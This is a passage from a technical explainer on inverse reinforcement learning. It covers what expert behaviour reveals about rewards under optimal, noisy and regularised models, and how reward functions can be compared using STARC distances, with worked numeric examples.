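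The analyst must also know how costly control is to the agent. If the control cost is α times the KL divergence, the analyst can recover only v/α from behaviour. The value difference in the 0.8/0.2 example is 1.39 if α = 1 and 13.9 if α = 10. Dvijotham and Todorov set α to 1, so they measure all costs in units of control cost. This doesn't harm predictions of one agent in one environment, but the analyst can't tell whether one person cares more about a destination than another or merely finds it easier to steer.

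Finally, the analyst must know p. This is reasonable for a pendulum, whose motion without control follows from physics. It is much less clear what a person in a city would do if they had no preferences about where to go.

### Estimating the values directly

With a finite record, the observed frequencies only approximate π, and the ratios from different states may disagree. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore look for the values that make the observed transitions most likely. Let N_in(s) be the number of recorded transitions into s and N_out(s) the number out of it. Apart from a term that does not depend on v, the negative log-likelihood is

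L(v) = Σₛ N_in(s) v(s) + Σₛ N_out(s) log Σₛ' p(s'|s) exp(−v(s'))

The first part is linear in v and the second is a sum of convex functions, so every local minimum of L is global. Their algorithm, OptV, minimises L with Newton's method and then computes q from the explicit formula. It needs only the counts, so the record doesn't have to be made up of unbroken trajectories.

If 80 of 100 transitions end in i and 20 in j, with passive odds of 0.5 each, L is lowest when v(j) − v(i) = log 4, as before. Adding c to both values raises the first part of L by 100c and lowers the second by the same amount, so L doesn't change. Convexity makes a solution easy to find, but it doesn't determine the constant or make up for missing data. When Todorov inferred values for a simulated car on a hill, he got no estimates for states the car never entered in the recorded data.

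OptV is fast because it never solves the forward problem, which is to find the best behaviour for a given cost. Most earlier algorithms guess a cost, solve for the best behaviour, compare it with the data, then adjust the cost and repeat. OptQ, the second algorithm in the 2010 paper, also searches over costs. Its likelihood is convex in q, at least for the first-exit problems that Dvijotham and Todorov analyse, but each step requires solving for z. The two algorithms give identical results when each state has its own free parameter. They can differ when states are described by a smaller set of features, because a weighted sum of features for v does not generally correspond to a weighted sum for q.

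*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) criticises the reliance on values because good features for values are hard to construct and do not carry over from one domain to another. Dvijotham and Todorov had already acknowledged that features for costs are usually easier to design. But they argued that algorithms that search over costs still have to solve the forward problem, which in large problems requires features for values or policies as well.

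### What maximum entropy IRL was inverting

Brian Ziebart and colleagues published maximum entropy IRL in 2008. It assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of minus its total cost, and finds the costs that best fit the observed paths. The method fits a probability distribution, but it was not clear what decision problem an agent would have to be solving to produce that distribution until Dvijotham and Todorov found one.

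Their argument is short. In a first-exit LMDP, G(s) = z(s) exp(q(s)), so the optimal policy is

π(s'|s) = p(s'|s) exp(−q(s)) z(s')/z(s)

The probability of a whole path is the product of these terms. Each z in a numerator cancels the z in the next denominator, leaving z(s₀) in the denominator and the exponential of minus the terminal cost in the numerator. The probability of the path is its passive probability, times the exponential of minus its total state cost, divided by z(s₀). If the passive dynamics are uniform, this is the distribution that Ziebart and colleagues assumed.

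When states have different numbers of successors or paths have different lengths, the passive probability varies from path to path, so the match needs a small correction. If state s has k(s) equally likely successors, each visit to it multiplies the path's probability by 1/k(s), which has the same effect as adding log k(s) to the state's cost. The two methods still describe the same behaviour, but the costs they assign to state s differ by log k(s).

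By this result, an analyst who uses maximum entropy IRL in this form assumes that the agent would move at random if it exerted no control. Dvijotham and Todorov consider this a poor assumption for physical systems. For example, a walking robot can save effort by letting its legs swing, and a model with uniform passive dynamics does not capture this.

### Is it the right problem?

Dvijotham and Todorov anticipate the objection that an LMDP differs from the problem analysts usually want to solve. Few agents can set the probabilities of the next state directly. A driver can turn the wheel, but can't choose an arbitrary distribution over positions and accept a penalty based on its divergence from coasting.

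They first reply that the formulation is newer than the ordinary MDP but no less natural. Analysts often use MDPs to model the physical world, where actions are continuous and systems move even when nobody controls them. In continuous time, the KL cost becomes a familiar quadratic cost on control effort. This is a good defence for many mechanical systems, but Todorov acknowledges in his 2009 article that it is a significant limitation that the agent's controls and the random noise must be able to cause the same transitions. That excludes, for example, a boat that the wind pushes sideways but whose motor only drives it forwards. The model also ties the control cost to the noise, so the cost is high where there is little noise.

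The second reply is that an analyst can embed an ordinary MDP in an LMDP. For each state, the analyst looks for a state cost q and passive dynamics p that give every ordinary action the same cost in both problems. In the inverse problem the original state cost is unknown, so Dvijotham and Todorov assume that the action costs are known and that each state has as many actions as possible successors. The embedded agent can choose distributions that no ordinary action produces, so its solution is an approximation. Todorov had tested the forward version on a machine-repair problem with 100 states and 50 time steps. The resulting policy cost 0.9 per cent more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64 per cent more. Neither paper proves a bound on the error.

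The 2010 paper tests the inverse version on a grid with obstacles. The expert solves an ordinary MDP in which the cost depends only on the state, with one action for each neighbouring square, including diagonals. An action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to one of the other neighbours at random, and the discount factor is 0.5. All the algorithms receive the exact visiting frequencies under the optimal policy, which is equivalent to an infinite record. For this grid, the embedding gives uniform passive dynamics.

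OptV was faster than the three earlier algorithms it was compared with at every grid size. The cost of its policy was 6 per cent above the optimum on the grid of size 9 and 0.3 per cent above it on the grid of size 40. OptQ, which is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL here, gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. Two of the earlier algorithms recovered the expert's policy exactly but gave no cost function. Ng and Russell's heuristic gave one, but the values it implied were quite different from the true values, while OptV's were very similar to them.

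The similarity is encouraging, but the uniqueness result can't explain it, because the expert in this test is an ordinary optimal agent and many state costs lead to the same optimal policy. Doubling every cost, for example, doesn't change the data, so OptV would return the same answer for both sets of costs. The embedding selects one cost from the feasible set, much as Ng and Russell's heuristic does, and it happened to select a good one for this grid. The low discount factor may also have helped. With γ = 0.5, a cost ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth of its size, so the test shows little about experts who plan far ahead.

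OptV did even better on a problem in its own class. On a simulated inverted pendulum with 70 × 70 states, it recovered the optimal policy with a relative error below 10⁻⁹. Its average cost was 13.06, compared with 41.15 and 57.21 for two earlier algorithms, although Dvijotham and Todorov had to give those algorithms a coarse set of actions to keep their running times manageable. These results again assume exact transition probabilities. In a related pendulum task with 12,000 recorded transitions, estimating a separate value for each state worked poorly, but a version with ten adjustable features recovered the values quite accurately.

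### When the passive dynamics are unknown

Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017), in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, considered the case where the analyst must infer the passive dynamics as well as the cost. Uniqueness then fails, because we can explain any observed policy π by setting p = π and q = 0. This describes an agent that has no preferences, does nothing, and drifts exactly as observed. If a person walks from the square to the station eight times in ten, we can't tell from the data whether they like the station or whether people in that square tend to end up there anyway.

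Kohjima and colleagues respond with a Bayesian method, which uses prior assumptions to favour some combinations of p and q over others. They also pool several agents that have different costs but share the same passive dynamics. In a test on car navigation data from Yokohama, they treated trips from three periods of the day as three agents. Their method predicted new trips better than OptV with uniform passive dynamics. This supports estimating p instead of assuming it is uniform, but it doesn't show that the method divided the behaviour correctly between p and q, because every division that reproduces the same policies predicts equally well.

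If we add any function h(s) to every agent's values, and multiply each passive probability p(s'|s) by exp(γh(s')) before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the changes cancel in the formula for the policy and every agent behaves as before. Each agent's state cost changes by the same function of the state, so the differences between agents' costs stay the same. With enough overlap between successor sets, pooled data therefore determine how one driver's costs differ from another's, up to a constant, but they can't separate preferences that all the drivers share from the passive dynamics.

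Other researchers have studied unknown dynamics in ordinary MDPs. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the reward and the transition probabilities together, and allow some uncertainty about which states and actions exist. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what optimal actions reveal about unknown dynamics when the observer sees them for every reward in a known class. If the rewards can depend on the next state, the actions determine the transition probabilities in every state that has at least two actions. The ambiguity Kohjima and colleagues describe therefore arises partly because the observer has few behaviours to compare and doesn't know the costs behind any of them.

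### Later algorithms

Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, replaces the known passive dynamics with a set of baseline transitions from random behaviour. The method trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the baseline ones. The classifier estimates the logarithm of π/p, and its structure splits this into a state reward and a difference in values. Uchibe applied the method to Atari video games, using 1.5 million frames of play by three people. The method estimates the reward only up to the unknown factor 1/α. The uniqueness result also does not strictly apply, because a player can't choose transition probabilities at will. Uchibe calls IRL ill-posed and judges the inferred rewards by how well they help a new agent learn, without comparing them directly with the games' scores.

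*On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems* (Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the agent sets its own transitions. The agent instead chooses ordinary actions at random, favouring those with low expected future cost, and the cost can change over time. Estimating the values is still a convex problem. On a simulated pendulum, the paper's algorithm took 40 seconds on average, while two maximum entropy algorithms took 25 and 28 minutes. The agent in this test looked only one step ahead, so the algorithm did not have to separate immediate costs from later ones. Convexity does not guarantee a unique answer here. Two candidate costs predict the same choices, and so fit any record equally well, if in each state the expected difference between them is the same for every available action.

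## What does a noisy expert reveal that an optimal one does not?

An optimal commuter who prefers the tram takes it every day, whether the bus is a minute or an hour slower. A commuter who sometimes makes mistakes, or whose reasons vary from day to day, takes the bus more often when the difference is small. The share of bus trips therefore shows roughly how large the difference is.

For an MCE expert, the formula for the policy makes this exact. If we divide the probability of one action by the probability of another in the same state, V_soft(s) cancels, and taking logarithms gives

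α log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)) = Q_soft(s,a) − Q_soft(s,a')

With α = 1, a commuter who takes the tram 73 per cent of the time values it about 1 more than the bus, and one who takes it 99 per cent of the time values it about 4.6 more. In the two-state example, the expert takes the better action 71 per cent of the time in each state, so the gap in value between the two actions is 0.9 in both. In the same environment, penalties of 100 in one state and 0.01 in the other fitted an optimal expert's behaviour equally well.

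Cao and colleagues point out that an optimal policy does not vary smoothly with the reward. Most small changes in the reward have no effect on the policy, and a few make the agent switch actions abruptly. An MCE expert's action probabilities, by contrast, change whenever the gap between two action values changes.

The same is true when people compare two stretches of behaviour and say which is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons reveal only the ranking, while comparisons with Boltzmann errors also reveal how much better one stretch is than the other. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Unlimited data is a demanding assumption if the expert is good. With α = 0.1, the expert in the two-state example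 errs about once in 8,100 visits to a state, and the estimate of the gap depends entirely on how often it errs.

### One reward for every value function

An action value adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes later, and the policy doesn't show how much comes from each. Cao and colleagues describe exactly what this leaves open. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. They prove that there is exactly one reward for which π is the MCE policy and v is the soft value function:

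r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) v(s')

It is easy to see that there can't be more than one. Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and writing out Q_soft gives

α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V_soft(s') − V_soft(s)

If the soft value function is v, the reward is the only unknown in this equation, and solving for it gives the formula in the theorem.

It remains to show that this reward really does have v as its soft value function. Let V be its actual soft value function, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/α. Substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equation and simplifying gives

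exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) g(s'))

The right-hand side is an average over actions, and each exponent is γ times an average of g, so the right-hand side is at most exp(γ max g). In the state where g is largest, this gives max g ≤ γ max g. Because γ is below 1, max g can't be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy formula returns π.

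Metelli and colleagues construct the rewards for an optimal expert in the same way, but with the advantage A(s,a) in place of α log π(a|s). The observer knows α log π(a|s) exactly, whereas an optimal expert's behaviour doesn't reveal the size of the penalties in A(s,a). The value function is arbitrary in both cases.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and m actions, the reward has nm entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(m − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns undetermined, one value v(s) for each state. In the two-state example there are four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities, so the feasible set is a plane in four-dimensional space, whereas the optimal expert left a four-dimensional region. The table shows three rewards from that plane, with α = 1.

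| | v(1) = 12.4, v(2) = 13.4 | v(1) = 0, v(2) = 0 | v(1) = 10, v(2) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action a (stay) | 0 | −1.24 | −0.24 |
| State 1, action b (move) | 0 | −0.34 | 9.66 |
| State 2, action a (stay) | 1 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| State 2, action b (move) | 1 | −1.24 | −10.24 |

The first column is the original reward, and all three rewards produce the same probabilities in both states. In the last column, state 1 is worth 10 more than state 2, but the agent leaves it 71 per cent of the time because leaving earns 9.66. The columns differ only by potential shaping, so the noise has removed the uncertainty about the penalties but not about shaping.

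### The log-policy as a reward

Setting v = 0 removes the last two terms of the formula and leaves

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s)

An analyst can compute this reward using only a table of how often the expert takes each action, without knowing where the actions lead or how much the expert cares about the future. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator. It fits the behaviour perfectly, and the expert's policy is the best one for it, but it differs from the true reward by a shaping term in which Φ is the expert's true soft value function.

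Under the log-policy reward, every state has a value of zero. The rewards are logarithms of probabilities, so none is positive, and on average the entropy bonus cancels them exactly. Since no state is better than any other, an agent with this reward has no reason to plan and would behave the same way if γ were 0.

Someone who saves money every month may dislike saving but want to own a house. Under the log-policy reward, the same person enjoys saving for its own sake, values owning the house no more than not owning it, and buys it once there is enough money because they enjoy buying houses at that point. Both accounts fit equally well, however long we watch the saver in the same circumstances. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of IRL. They show that observing behaviour under the same reward, but with a second discount factor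 or in a sufficiently different environment, can separate the two.

They also argue that many IRL methods implicitly assume the short-sighted account. They interpret the path probabilities in maximum entropy methods as assuming a constant value function. That interpretation isn't always necessary, because Dvijotham and Todorov derived the same kind of path distribution from an agent that plans ahead.

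*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the log-policy reward as a "pseudo-reward" to calculate how much better one policy is than another in the expert's environment. This works because shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. However, the pseudo-reward gives no information about which of the feasible rewards the expert has.

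### How economists reached the same result

Economists arrived at this model because they had trouble fitting optimal behaviour to data. An optimal policy normally picks a single action in each state, so everyone in the same situation should do the same thing. Real people in the same recorded situation make different choices, which a model can't explain if it gives some of them a probability of zero. In 1987 John Rust dealt with this by adding the hidden momentary appeals to the agent's rewards, extending a model of one-off choices that Daniel McFadden had published in 1973. The appeals follow a Gumbel distribution mainly because it gives simple formulas, whereas a normal distribution would require heavy computation.

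In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that choice probabilities determine the differences between action values, as in the first equation of this section. But choices alone do not determine the reward, even if the researcher knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust credit this negative result to Hotz and Miller's paper, to work by Rust in 1994 and by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, and to the 1999 shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Economists often face a harder problem, because they may not know the discount factor or the agent's beliefs about the transitions. They usually fix the reward of one action in every state in advance, which supplies the n missing numbers.

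In machine learning, Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula while trying to predict behaviour without assuming more than the demonstrations supported. In 2010 they proposed choosing the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that accumulate the same features as the expert on average. The solution is the MCE policy for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Each weight is the Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the policy match the expert on that feature, and it measures how strongly that condition restricts the choice of policy.

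Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are the same. The proof relies on the fact that, for any list of numbers xₐ, log Σₐ exp(xₐ) answers two different questions:

- What is the highest possible value of Σₐ qₐxₐ plus the entropy of q, if we can choose any probability distribution q?
- What is the expected value of the best option, if option a is worth xₐ plus an independent Gumbel term with mean zero and unit scale?

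In both cases, option a has probability exp(xₐ)/Σ exp(x). Setting x to the action values gives the entropy-seeking agent and the economists' agent the same Bellman equation, and so the same policy. Kang concludes that no one can distinguish the two agents using records of states, actions and next states.

Rawat and Rust give a formula that helps to explain the coincidence. When the economists' agent takes an action that has probability π(a|s), the hidden appeal of that action averages −α log π(a|s). In the two-state example, the expert takes the worse action 29 per cent of the time. The hidden appeal averages 1.24 when it takes that action and 0.34 when it takes the better one, because the agent needs a stronger momentary reason to do something it rarely does. Averaging over all the actions gives α times the entropy of the policy, so the entropy bonus equals the average hidden appeal of the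 options that the economists' agent chooses.

The theorem of Cao and colleagues therefore covers both kinds of agent. It mainly adds to the older result a complete description of the feasible set. Every function v gives one feasible reward, and these are all the feasible rewards.

### Boltzmann-rational experts and rewards that depend on the next state

Cao and colleagues assume a maximum causal entropy (MCE) expert and a reward r(s,a). Skalse and colleagues also consider Boltzmann-rational experts and let the reward depend on the next state. They prove that both kinds of noisy policy determine r(s,a,s') up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution if the observer knows the environment and the noise level.

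The proof for the MCE expert uses the exponential formula, under which the action probabilities in a state stay the same if and only if every action value there changes by the same number. The policy therefore determines Q_soft up to one unknown number B(s) per state. If two soft action-value functions differ by B(s), then by the soft Bellman equation the corresponding expected rewards differ by B(s) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) B(s'), which is potential shaping. Any remaining difference between the two rewards doesn't change the expected reward of any state and action, so it is S'-redistribution.

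A Boltzmann-rational expert uses ordinary action values, so its most probable action a* in each state is an optimal one and has zero advantage. The advantages of the other actions follow from their probabilities relative to a*:

A(s,a) = (1/β) log(π(a|s)/π(a*|s))

These advantages and an arbitrary value function give all the feasible rewards, just as in the recipe for an optimal expert.

The two models leave the same kind of ambiguity, but they usually give different feasible sets for the same observed policy. Suppose α and β are both 1, and the expert chooses one action 99 per cent of the time in one state and splits its choices evenly between two actions in another. With v = 0, the MCE formula gives the first state's preferred action a reward of −0.01 and each of the second state's two actions −0.69. The Boltzmann formula gives all three a reward of 0. In most environments, potential shaping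 can't remove this difference, and the two feasible sets then have no reward in common. An analyst who picks the wrong noise model may therefore exclude the true reward, even with unlimited data.

If the reward can also depend on the next state, the two-state example has eight unknown rewards instead of four. The policy still gives only two numbers, so six unknowns remain free. Two of these are the values v(1) and v(2). The other four are rewards for transitions that never happen, such as choosing to stay and ending up in the other state.

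Skalse and colleagues also consider an observer who sees only the expert's trajectories and has to infer the policy from them. A noisy expert eventually takes every action, so it visits every state it can reach from its starting point. Only the rewards for transitions it can never reach become completely unconstrained. In the two-state example, an optimal expert that starts in state 2 never leaves it, but the noisy expert leaves on 29 per cent of its visits, so the observer soon learns how it behaves in both states.

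### Why the scale seems to be known

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it does change a noisy policy. Doubling the rewards in the two-state example raises the gap between the action values from 0.9 to 1.8, and the probability of the better action from 71 to 86 per cent. The noisy expert's behaviour therefore seems to reveal how large its rewards are.

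However, doubling α as well brings the probability back to 71 per cent. As with the control cost in an LMDP, behaviour determines only the ratio r/α. The theorems yield a definite scale because they assume that α or β is known. Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the reward and the noise level can't be identified separately. They set the noise level to 1 and interpret all rewards in those units. If the noise level is unknown, positive scaling is another transformation of the reward that behaviour can't rule out.

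In the economists' version, α measures how much the hidden part of each option's appeal varies. If a researcher starts recording the weather, for example, hidden reasons account for less of a commuter's behaviour, so α falls. The commuter's dislike of delays hasn't changed, but it looks larger when measured in units of α.

We can compare the gaps in one person's action values without knowing α, as long as the noise level is the same throughout. Under the MCE formula, choosing an option over a single alternative 99 per cent of the time reflects a gap 4.2 times as large as choosing it 75 per cent of the time. But this figure depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If the hidden appeals followed a normal distribution, the ratio would be about 3.4. The extra information from a noisy expert is only as reliable as the assumed link between probabilities and gaps, which is hard to check from one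 person's choices in a fixed environment.

### Other regularisers and constraints

Terms other than entropy can also make an agent spread its choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace entropy with a general regulariser, a convex function f of behaviour that the agent subtracts from its return. They also allow constraints, which limit the expected discounted total of some cost, such as time spent in a dangerous area. Skalse and Abate credit an extension to constraints and other regularisers to Metelli and colleagues (2023). This is probably a mistake, because the work they describe, including its analysis of sample complexity, matches Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's paper.

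Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward explains the observed behaviour exactly when it is a sum of the following parts:

- the slope of the regulariser f at the observed behaviour
- any potential shaping
- any non-negative multiple of the cost in each constraint that the agent only just satisfies
- a penalty of any size for each action the agent never takes

The earlier results are special cases of this. For an unconstrained MCE expert, the slope is α log π(a|s) and the last two parts drop out, leaving the formula of Cao and colleagues. For an unconstrained optimal expert, f is zero, and the penalties for the actions it never takes are the ζ in the recipe of Metelli and colleagues.

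The penalties can return even if the expert has a regulariser. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, a single state has two actions with rewards 0 and 2. With entropy as the regulariser and α = 1, the agent chooses the better action 88 per cent of the time, and we can recover the gap of 2 exactly. If the regulariser is instead half the sum of the squared probabilities, the agent always chooses the better action, as it would for any gap of 1 or more. For smaller gaps, it chooses the better action with probability (1 + gap)/2, so we can again recover the gap exactly.

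The entropy term differs in that its slope becomes infinite as the probability of an action approaches zero, so the agent always gains by keeping a small chance of taking every action, however bad. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any regulariser with this property rules out the arbitrary penalties. The squared-probability regulariser lacks it, and so does sparse Tsallis entropy, which other IRL researchers have used because it lets an agent drop poor actions completely.

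This is a concern for applications to people, who often don't consider some of their options. If a shopper never buys a certain brand, the brand must be extremely unattractive under an MCE model, and more so as the purchase record grows. Under a regulariser that allows zero probabilities, the brand may be only slightly worse than the least attractive one the shopper does buy.

Constraints cause a similar problem even if the regulariser is entropy. Suppose the agent in the single-state example may choose the better action at most 75 per cent of the time. Without the limit it would do so 88 per cent of the time, so it chooses that action exactly 75 per cent of the time. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the gap is at least log 3, or about 1.1, because any larger gap leads to the same behaviour. An observer who doesn't know about the limit infers a gap of exactly log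 3, when the true gap is 2. The inferred reward reproduces the agent's current behaviour, but an observer who relies on it will wrongly predict that the agent would behave the same way if the limit were lifted.

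## When is the remaining ambiguity harmless?

Infinitely many reward functions are usually consistent with the observed behaviour. This ambiguity does little harm to an analyst who only wants to copy the expert, but other uses require more information about the reward.

### Sources and uses

Skalse and colleagues describe both data sources and uses as functions of the reward, which makes them easy to compare. A data source is a function f that returns what the analyst observes, such as the Boltzmann-rational policy for that reward. A use is a function g that returns what the analyst wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. Each function divides all rewards into classes, and two rewards are in the same class if the function returns the same result for both. Even unlimited data from f cannot distinguish rewards in the same class of f, but the analyst doesn't need to distinguish rewards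 that are in the same class of g.

A use tolerates the ambiguity of a source if every class of f lies entirely inside a class of g:

if f(r₁) = f(r₂), then g(r₁) = g(r₂)

With unlimited data, a learning algorithm finds a reward that produces the same data as the true one. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if all rewards that produce the same data also give the same answer to the question being asked, because the algorithm's answer is then correct. Otherwise, two rewards produce identical data but different answers, so the algorithm must give the wrong answer for at least one of them.

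The same condition orders data sources. One source is at least as informative as another if its classes fit inside the other's classes. The table lists four objects that an analyst might observe or want to compute, starting with the most informative. The last column applies to the two-state example with rewards of the form r(s,a), which has four unknown rewards.

| Object | Changes to the reward that leave it the same | Free numbers in the example |
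|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values Q | S'-redistribution | 0 |
| Policy of a noisy expert with a known noise level | The above and potential shaping | 2 |
| Order of all policies | The above and positive scaling | 3 |
| Set of all optimal policies | Every optimality-preserving transformation | 4, within limits |

If two rewards give the same intermediate object, such as action values, then anything computed from that object is also the same for both, so we don't need a separate proof for each kind of policy. For example, the robot with the charger has the same action values whether its reward favours success or failure. Optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies depend on the reward only through these values, so watching the robot can't tell us which outcome it prefers.

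An analyst can compute the state values V from the action values Q by taking the largest action value in each state, but can't compute V from a noisy policy, because potential shaping changes V without changing the policy. Even unlimited data from a noisy expert therefore can't show which of two states the expert values more.

Some data sources cannot be ranked, because each reveals something about the reward that the other does not. Redistribution leaves action values unchanged but can change the total reward along a particular path, while some kinds of shaping change action values but leave that total unchanged. An analyst with data on both action values and path totals would know more than one with either alone.

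### Rewards that rank all policies alike

An analyst who wants to train an agent needs a reward with the right optimal policies, but that may not be enough, because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning algorithms don't always find the best policy. If training ends with a policy that is merely good under the learned reward, the analyst also needs that reward to rank the other policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues left open the question of which rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate (2023) answered it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proving that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

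These changes preserve the ranking because they affect all policies alike. It is harder to show that no other change preserves it, but the geometry of occupancy measures (the discounted counts of the actions taken in each state) helps explain why none does. A reward defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures and ranks policies by how far along it their measures lie.

With n states and m actions, an occupancy measure has nm entries. The number of visits to each state must match the number of arrivals, which gives n equations, so the possible measures form a solid within a flat region of n(m − 1) dimensions. If two rewards point in different directions within this region, they rank some pair of points in the solid differently. Rewards with the same policy order must therefore point the same way within the region, although one may be longer, which is positive scaling. They can also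 differ in directions perpendicular to the region, because this adds the same amount to every policy's return. There are n such directions, as many as there are values in a potential function Φ, and potential shaping accounts for all of them. Redistribution adds ambiguity only if the reward depends on the next state.

Shaping and redistribution leave the optimal advantages A(s,a) unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same number. By the theorem, two rewards therefore order policies the same way exactly when their optimal advantages are proportional.

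### What an expert reveals in its own environment

A correctly modelled Boltzmann-rational or MCE expert reveals its reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Neither changes the policy order, so every feasible reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, including policies the expert has never followed. An observer who doesn't know the noise level can't rule out positive scaling either, but scaling also preserves the order. We can't tell whether the person who saves for a house enjoys saving or only wants the house, but the ranking of savings plans for that person is the same either way, as long as the circumstances stay the same.

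An optimal expert reveals much less about the order. Suppose a commuter chooses between a tram, a bus and walking, and the choice has no effect on later days. The table compares two possible rewards.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Tram | 2 | 2 |
| Bus | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Walking | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal commuter | Always takes the tram | Always takes the tram |
| Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 (tram, bus, walking) | 57%, 35%, 8% | 74%, 16%, 10% |
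| Taking the bus every day | 1.5 per day | 0.5 per day |
| Tossing a coin between the tram and walking | 1 per day | 1 per day |

The two rewards even rank the three options identically, but the bus is better than the coin toss under only one of them. The optimal commuter takes the tram under both, so no record of tram rides can show which reward is correct. We can tell from the noisy commuter's choices, which show where the bus's value lies between those of the other two options.

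Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except those with a single state and two actions, has two rewards with the same optimal policies but different policy orders. An optimal expert can still reveal the order in special cases. If we know that the commuter uses every optimal option, and they sometimes take the tram and sometimes the bus but never walk, then the tram and bus must be equally good and walking must be worse. A policy is then better the less it involves walking. More generally, we know the order if at most one action in the whole environment has a negative advantage, because the size of a single penalty affects only the scale. With two or more such actions, we don't know the ratio between their penalties. If we don't know whether the expert uses all its optimal actions, even the set of optimal policies is uncertain.

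These conclusions also assume that the analyst will use the reward with the same transition function and discount factor. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A while it is available, but if A becomes unreachable, the agent chooses C, the user's least favourite option.

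### Why ordinary distance misleads

In practice a learned reward is never exactly right, so analysts need to measure how wrong it is. The usual method was to train a policy on the learned reward and score that policy with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad score may result from the training algorithm instead of the learned reward. Comparing the two rewards directly would avoid both problems.

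The Euclidean (L2) distance between two rewards, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, does not reliably show whether they order policies similarly. It can be tiny for rewards with opposite policy orders. For any reward r and a small number ε, the rewards ε·r and −ε·r are almost identical as lists of numbers, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other. With ε = 0.01 and the original reward of the two-state example, they are only 0.03 apart. The distance can also be huge for rewards with the same order, such as r and 1,000·r.

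### Building a better distance in three steps

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) solves this by putting both rewards into a standard form before comparing them. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison" and refers to a family of distances built the same way.

The first step, canonicalisation, replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to fix a policy π, such as choosing at random, and compute

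c(s,a) = Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')] − V^π(s)

This is the advantage of action a for an agent that otherwise follows π. Averaging over next states removes any redistribution of reward among them. Shaping by Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels the shaping terms in the reward. π must be the same for all rewards, because canonicalisation has to be linear in the reward.

The second step, normalisation, divides the result by its length, which removes positive scaling. If the result is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good and normalisation leaves it unchanged. The third step measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. Half the L2 distance is convenient because it always lies between 0 and 1.

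In the two-state example, an agent that chooses at random has V^π(1) = 4.5 and V^π(2) = 5.5 under the original reward. The next table compares that reward with four others. Each list gives the numbers for staying in state 1, leaving state 1, staying in state 2 and leaving state 2.

| Reward | Numbers | Canonicalised | Normalised | L2 distance from original | STARC distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
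| Original | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.45, 0.45, 0.45, −0.45 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped with Φ(1) = −1, Φ(2) = 1 | 0.1, 1.9, 0.9, −0.9 | −0.45, 0.45, 0.45, −0.45 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 0, 0, 100, 100 | −45, 45, 45, −45 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 140 | 0 |
| Multiplied by −1 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 0.45, −0.45, −0.45, 0.45 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Penalties of 100 and 0.01 | −100, 0, 0, −0.01 | −72.5, 72.5, 22.5, −22.5 | −0.68, 0.68, 0.21, −0.21 | 100 | 0.24 |

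The L2 distance hardly distinguishes the shaped reward, which ranks policies the same way as the original, from the negative one, which reverses the ranking. The last reward has the same optimal policy as the original but ranks policies differently, and its STARC distance of 0.24 reflects this.

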